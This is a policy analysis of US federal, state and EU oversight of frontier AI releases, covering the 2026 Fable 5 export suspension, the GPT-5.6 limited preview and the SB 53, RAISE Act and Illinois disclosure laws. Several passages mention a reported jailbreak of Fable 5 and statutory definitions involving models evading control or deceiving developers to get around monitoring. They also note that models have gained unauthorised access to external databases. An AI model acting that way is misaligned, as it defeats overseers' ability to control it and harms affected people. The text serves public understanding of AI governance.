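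The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to prevent the models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, an external auditor or evaluator would assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors would oversee the whole process.

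Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

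Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA (2026) lists SpaceX among the participants in place of xAI. The White House announced these milestones:

| Part of the accord | Agreed step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
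| External auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Neither the accord nor these milestones require companies to notify the government before releasing a model. Under the accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the internal teams and the auditors report to the board committee, which is not required to pass anything on to a federal agency. The announcement due by 31 December concerns a company's general process for controlling its models, so it does not have to mention any particular model.

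The accord may still improve the information the government gets from companies that volunteer for review. An external auditor could find a problem the developer had missed, which the developer could then report to CAISI or the NSA. But the promises are voluntary, and the accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. A signatory could meet every milestone and still release a new model without telling any federal agency.

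## When the government stopped or delayed a release: Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, before federal agencies had finished the voluntary review framework, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had just released, using a licensing order backed by criminal penalties. It also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and OpenAI complied. The two cases help show how much choice a developer has when federal officials object to a release.

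### Fable 5: three days on the market

Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from the general public because of their hacking ability. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Fable 5 does not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic's chatbot passes to a different model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

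At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

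Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The public had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

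### Conflicting accounts of the order

Both sides trace the order to a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Amazon reported the jailbreak, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him at length. Anthropic gave its own account in a statement on 12 June. News reports based on unnamed sources add to both accounts.

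| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | The administration had tried to stop the release and failed, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac | The government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release, a person close to the company told Reuters |
| What the jailbreak did | It made the model usable as a "cyber weapon", according to Sacks | It found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find |
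| After the report | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused, according to Sacks | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |
| Whether the order was justified | It was a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Sacks | The same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new frontier releases |

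A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The two accounts of what happened before the launch may both be partly true, since one agency could have approved Fable 5 after another objected. The Axios report refers to the model as Mythos, so it may describe an earlier dispute.

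It is harder to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic wrote that it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers do this every day, but attackers also have to find a flaw before exploiting it, so a request that sounds harmless could still help them. The seriousness depends more on whether Fable 5 found flaws that other available models would have missed. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter on 14 June. The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

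News organisations that saw Lutnick's letter also described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Most likely, Lutnick named the kind of risk the regulation covers but gave no facts about these models, which fits Anthropic's complaint that it received no specific details.

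Some observers suspected that the export order was retaliation against Anthropic. Hostility may have made the government's response harsher, but it does not explain both cases. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. But Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, and officials also sought limits on a model from OpenAI, which had recently signed its own Pentagon contract.

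### GPT-5.6: a preview at the government's request

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. It had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI instead released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it.

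The request followed concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Unlike in the Fable 5 case, nobody had publicly reported a specific flaw.

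The government probably approved OpenAI's participating partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the government first had to clear customers, Axios reports that it had approved the participants, and TechSpot reports that approval was case by case. OpenAI's launch announcement said only that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only sent officials a list. According to Gold, OpenAI told reporters that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

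On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The preview had by then lasted 12 days. When it began, OpenAI expected a general release "in the coming weeks". The process was in practice closer to approval than to a waiting period, because OpenAI had not announced a date for going ahead if officials did nothing.

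The agencies did not finish their framework until August, so neither case shows how its written rules work. But the GPT-5.6 launch did go through the stages in section 3 of Executive Order 14409.

### What export-control law lets Commerce order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for exports of sensitive civilian technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

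The bureau usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of some advanced AI models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Lutnick instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions.

Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

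Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter relied on. The first, a military intelligence regulation published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows an individual notice when there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a section of the 2018 Act, permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

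The Harvard Law Review essay calls the military-intelligence rule an odd basis for restricting everyone. Commerce could answer that a user in France might pass a model's output to someone in China, which would be diversion. But that reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful technology.

The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve American citizens, but the company shut off their access too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), and a mistake could have brought criminal penalties. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. American business customers could also have foreign staff. Legion, an American legal-technology company, has Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer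 sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company that already verified its customers' nationality could have complied with the order and kept serving Americans.

**Whether using a model is an export.** An export licence requirement can apply only to exports. Sending someone a model's weights fits the term well, since the weights are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, only answers from a model on the company's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) therefore describes the order as extending export law to "the mere usage" of a model.

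The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a model probably does not "release" its technology, and without a release there is no deemed export. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner as a deemed export.

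Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which the model's answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. This avoids the question of whether the user has received the model. It would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

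*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a persuasive account of the law's purpose, but it does not show that answering a customer's question is an export. Commerce's authority is strongest over the model's weights and much less certain over ordinary use of the model.

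Other existing powers also have gaps. The president can impose economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. An executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology was written to address imports.

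### Notice, reasons and appeal

A developer may get no warning. The letter to Anthropic took effect the day it arrived, and the government did not publish it. Under the regulation, the risk must be unacceptable, but the bureau does not have to disclose its evidence. If the company then applies for a licence, the bureau reviews the application with "a presumption of denial". Anthropic's technical staff instead met officials almost daily, and Lutnick removed the licence requirement after negotiations.

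The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* lets a person "directly and adversely affected" by a bureau decision ask the Under Secretary to reconsider it, with exceptions for some types of decision. Even when this appeal is available, it stays inside the Commerce Department, where the Under Secretary works for the Secretary, who signed this order himself.

Export-control decisions are also difficult to challenge in court. The 2018 Act, in section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts most of them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The exemption covers advance notice of new rules and judicial review. An earlier export statute had a similar exemption, and in 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, concluded that this exemption made licensing decisions "final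 and unreviewable". Courts may still hear claims that an official acted wholly outside the statute or violated the Constitution, but these are harder to win.

Legion brought such a challenge on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that using a model through the cloud is not an export. The company said losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, removing most of what Legion wanted the court to undo. Any order that lasts only a few weeks is likely to end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

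### The argument that this is licensing

Critics on the left and the right concluded from these events that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The Center for American Progress makes this argument from the left. On the right, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had already predicted, when Trump signed the executive order, that the voluntary programme would become compulsory.

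The argument's first premise is that the government can take a model off the market. Commerce did this to Fable 5 without a court order or a new statute. The legal doubts weaken this premise less than one might expect, because a company that loses its main product for weeks is harmed even if a judge later rules in its favour.

The critics also say that what happened to Anthropic led other developers to change their behaviour. The Center for American Progress considers it "certain" that OpenAI took note. Ghaffary and Eastland also report in Bloomberg that the decision to restrict Anthropic's models "reverberated" at OpenAI, and that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but OpenAI was already showing the government its plans before the export order. It may also have had commercial reasons to cooperate. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation'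 in the Chokepoint State* (2026), written before the Fable 5 order, argues that leading companies can gain influence and protection from competitors by working closely with the White House. Altman's public disappointment suggests that in this case pressure mattered more than commercial advantage.

The critics' remaining premise is that developers released their models only after officials agreed, and the government's own words support it. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and OpenAI waited for the administration's consent before the general launch of GPT-5.6. If developers expect the same treatment next time, they have reason to seek consent in advance, which would amount to de facto licensing.

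The Foundation for American Innovation's essay adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants at least know what standard they have to meet. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's discretion.

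Defenders of the administration can point out that the executive order disclaims mandatory licensing and that the export controls did not breach that disclaimer. But this does not refute the critics, whose claim is about what developers have to do in practice.

Sacks's account offers a better reply. If officials learned of a serious flaw and Anthropic refused to fix it, the government's action was more like recalling a dangerous product than licensing a new one. A recall responds to a problem with one product and leaves other companies free to sell theirs. This could justify the Fable 5 order if the flaw was as serious as Sacks says, but it does not explain why OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 before anyone had publicly identified a fault in it.

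The Just Security article on the "chokepoint state" predicted that judges would immediately block a permit system that Congress had not authorised. That is probably right about a formal system, but an informal one is harder to challenge. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order for a court to cancel. Anthropic did receive an order, but under a statute that largely excludes judicial review.

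On balance, the evidence supports the critics' description of what happened in June 2026. It is weaker as proof of a lasting system because it comes from two releases by two companies in the same month, before the framework existed.

### Later releases

OpenAI's Astra followed part of the same pattern. Altman said in September that the model had gone through federal review, but he did not say whether officials asked for a delay or a smaller launch, or whether OpenAI would have gone ahead without their agreement. The review alone therefore does not show that OpenAI needed permission. If a developer released a covered model over the government's objection and faced no penalty, that would show more clearly that permission is not required.

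## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

While federal agencies relied on voluntary agreements, three states passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties under Illinois's law start in 2027 and 2028. All three laws require a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a model, but none requires it to notify a state agency before the release.

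California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers would have needed safety protocols before they began training, and risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes SB 53 as a pared-down successor that omits provisions such as a mandatory "kill switch" for shutting a model down.

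CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, finds that in other states too, the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

### Whom California's law covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses two thresholds, one for the model and one for the company. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into several runs, which might have worked under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

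Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A small firm that adapts another company's model is probably not covered by the law, because it did not do most of the computing itself.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid those duties until its sales grew. The duties would apply to a subsidiary of a big technology company because its parent's revenue counts.

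### The safety framework

A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

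- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model has them, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also explain how the company secures unreleased model weights and how it reviews its precautions before deploying a model or using one extensively in-house.

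The Act does not prescribe the precautions, so a company could write a lax framework and release a risky model while fully complying with it. But a company that departs from its own framework faces a penalty, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable.

The company can also change its promise, and it has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. If it loosened its framework on 1 March and released a model on 10 March, it could wait until 31 March to publish the change, although the report published with the model might reveal some of it sooner.

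### The report due at launch

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for a new model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document developers often publish with a new model.

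The Act requires the developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deployment, but names no agency to receive it. The same chapter does require notice to an agency for other matters. A large developer must "transmit" summaries of internal-use risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and any frontier developer must "report" critical safety incidents to that office. Because the legislature set no such requirement for launches, a company can post its report and release the model to customers at the same time, giving state officials no earlier notice than the public.

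Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company can give a model to CAISI for testing without publishing anything. A preview in which partner companies use the model for their own work probably counts, so the report would be due when the preview starts, which may be weeks before the public launch.

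A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a report. The Act leaves it to large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

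### What the Office of Emergency Services receives

Every three months, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models. A company may set a different "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. This is the only routine duty through which California might learn of a model before its release, since a company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. The Act does not require the summary to name the model, give a planned release date or include test results. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

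A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
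- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

All but the last require actual harm. If a foreign government copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. A law meant to give early warning would need to cover such a theft, since the best time to respond is before anyone uses the weights.

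### Penalties and whistleblowers in California

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them, so the Act sets no fine if they fail to do so.

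SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect models or demand the tests behind a summary, so employees are an important check on what companies report. The Act protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report evidence of a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

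Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern outside review. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models, which would have given the developers some protection in lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer could have released a model without it. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

### New York: the bill that changed after it passed

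New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original text required developers to adopt safety and security protocols before releasing a model and to provide them to the relevant authorities.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes her compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, which used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's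 provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amended Act, set out in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the original article. Its thresholds, definition of deployment and transparency report match California's almost word for word. The main change for pre-notification is that developers no longer have to provide their safety protocols to the authorities. A large developer now publishes its framework on its website, as in California, and the Act does not require it to send a copy to any agency.

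That duty could return through regulation. The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and lets it consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. The New York office might also be able to require notice of individual models, but a developer could argue that this goes beyond the Act's purpose of "safety and transparency".

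**The disclosure statement.** From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without having a current disclosure statement on file with the office and paying its share of the office's costs. This looks like a licence, because it makes lawful release depend on a filing. But the required contents are about the company:

- its names and addresses;
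- its main owners, which for a private company means anyone with at least 5 per cent;
- three people the office can contact.

The Act does not require the statement to identify a model, describe its capabilities or give a release date. It also does not let the office reject a statement on safety grounds. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes ownership. Between renewals, it could release several models without filing again. However, the office can require the statement to include more information. If it required a list of current models, a new release might count as a material change and require an updated statement.

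A company that does not file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The penalty for a full year would be $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, although other penalties under the Act may also apply.

New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Developers must also submit summaries of internal-use risk every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, while developers in California can choose their own schedule. New York's attorney general may seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

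### Illinois: the same documents, with an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Otherwise, it closely follows the California and New York laws. Developers report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

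From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement, as in New York, but must renew it every year. The framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. The Act gives no separate start date for transparency reports. The full report must summarise assessments made under the framework, so requiring it before 2028 makes little sense. However, a developer could not safely assume that the basic report can also wait.

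The developer reports critical safety incidents to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. It also sends the agency summaries of internal-use risk every three months, unless the agency agrees to another schedule.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the part of the Act that covers the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries. The company pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report lists any material departures from the rules and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

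Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If they ask to see the report itself, the company can still apply the permitted redactions, so the auditor will often know more than the officials.

The audit makes it harder for a company to publish one set of precautions and follow another, but it comes too late to inform a release. If a company is audited each January and releases a model in February, eleven months might pass before an auditor examines how it handled the launch. The auditor also checks compliance with rules that the company largely wrote for itself, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

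Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the penalties match New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also apply to a failure to arrange the audit.

### Three agencies and three deadlines

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
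| Report published by deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the agency before each release | No | No | No |
| Filing about the company | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Every three months, or an agreed schedule |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
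| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawyers disagree about how well these laws fit together. Levi and colleagues call them part of "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model. The second description is more accurate for a launch, because the three states require nearly identical contents in a transparency report. One report can serve all three, provided that the summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

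The differences between the state laws are more noticeable after an accident. If a developer concluded on the morning of 1 March 2027 that a critical safety incident had occurred, it would have until the morning of 4 March to report it to New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to report it to California. Most companies will probably work to the shortest deadline and send all the reports together, so New York's rule may speed up reporting to California.

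All three laws also let the state agency designate a federal law or guidance document that sets equivalent standards for incident reports. Developers can then comply with it instead of the state standards. In Illinois, the federal rules must include comparable independent audits as well.

### California's first year

There is little public evidence of how well companies have complied with SB 53. Their frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised, aggregated information about incidents on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's first report on whistleblower disclosures is due the same day. Neither will let outsiders check whether a particular company reported everything it should have.

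The fullest study so far is *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026. It is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence, with companies designing and disclosing their own precautions and public bodies checking the claims. It calls the law "a critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

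Several of the writers are connected to those who apply the law or must obey it, including one who now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another now at Anthropic. This gives them practical knowledge, but it is also a reason to want independent evidence before judging the law a success.

According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. These basic questions were still open ten months after the law took effect. They mention no lawsuit or fine under SB 53 in their summary, which is weak evidence that there were none. Even a year without fines would not show that companies had complied. The attorney general can easily see that a transparency report is missing, but the state would usually need a whistleblower, an incident or an investigation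 to discover that a company broke its own framework.

The definition of an incident may also limit what developers report to the state. Singer and colleagues note that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to report such an intrusion unless it involved injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Few reports in the first official figures could therefore mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that most of what went wrong fell outside the definition.

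### Powers the state agencies lack

No agency can delay a release under these laws. They set no waiting period and require no model to pass a safety test, and their penalty sections provide only for monetary penalties. A developer could disclose an alarming test result in its transparency report and still launch the model that day. California could sue if the report were false or the developer had violated its own safety framework, but not if the report were honest and the framework lax enough to allow the release. SB 1047 would have given the state grounds to sue in that case if the model posed an unreasonable risk, because the bill would have banned releasing such models.

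A state legislature could try again to pass such a ban unless Congress prevents it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would, for three years, block state laws specifically regulating AI model development.

States cannot run the classified tests that federal agencies use to judge a model's hacking ability. They lack the benchmarks and the intelligence behind them, and their laws give them no access to models for testing. All three states may pass incident reports to the federal government, but no state law can make the NSA share its findings. A developer may also redact federal test results from its transparency report on national-security grounds, and California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California officials could therefore read a complete and lawful report on a new model without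 learning that a federal agency had found the model dangerous.

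## The European Union: notice when a model crosses a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act goes further than the three state laws because developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of each very large model they intend to market, often before they have finished training it. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act does not require developers to wait for an answer before they release a model.

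### How a model enters the category

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of "models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The Commission can adjust that figure as technology changes. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

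The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. A developer must include those used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not public. If it generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it counts the operations for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and exploratory research. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

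It can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a parent using 5 × 10^25 operations, keeps it only for research, and then distils it into a smaller model using 8 × 10^24. The smaller model would fall below the threshold, although much of its ability came from the parent. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but would first have to find out about it.

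Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 operations might therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. Developers must record their method and assumptions, and keep monitoring their compute after the first estimate.

### The two-week notice

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks. The two weeks run from when the model meets the threshold or from when "it becomes known that it will be met", so a developer can't wait for training to end if it already knows the model will meet the threshold. *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers can know this early because they plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance.

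The Commission therefore tells developers in its guidelines to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If a company calculates on 1 March that a run starting on 1 April will take its model to 3 × 10^25 operations, its notice is due by 15 March, though the model might not reach customers until the autumn. If the estimate is below the threshold and the company later decides to train the model further, taking it above the threshold, the two weeks start when the company knows the model will cross it. The notice could then come shortly before the launch, or even after it, because the guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life.

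The notice can be very short. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer arrived at the estimate. The guidelines do not require a planned release date, test results or a description of the model's security. The Commission may learn that a large model is coming months before an American state would, but the notice alone gives it less information than the US Commerce Department requested in its 2024 survey.

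If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the developer.

### Contesting the classification

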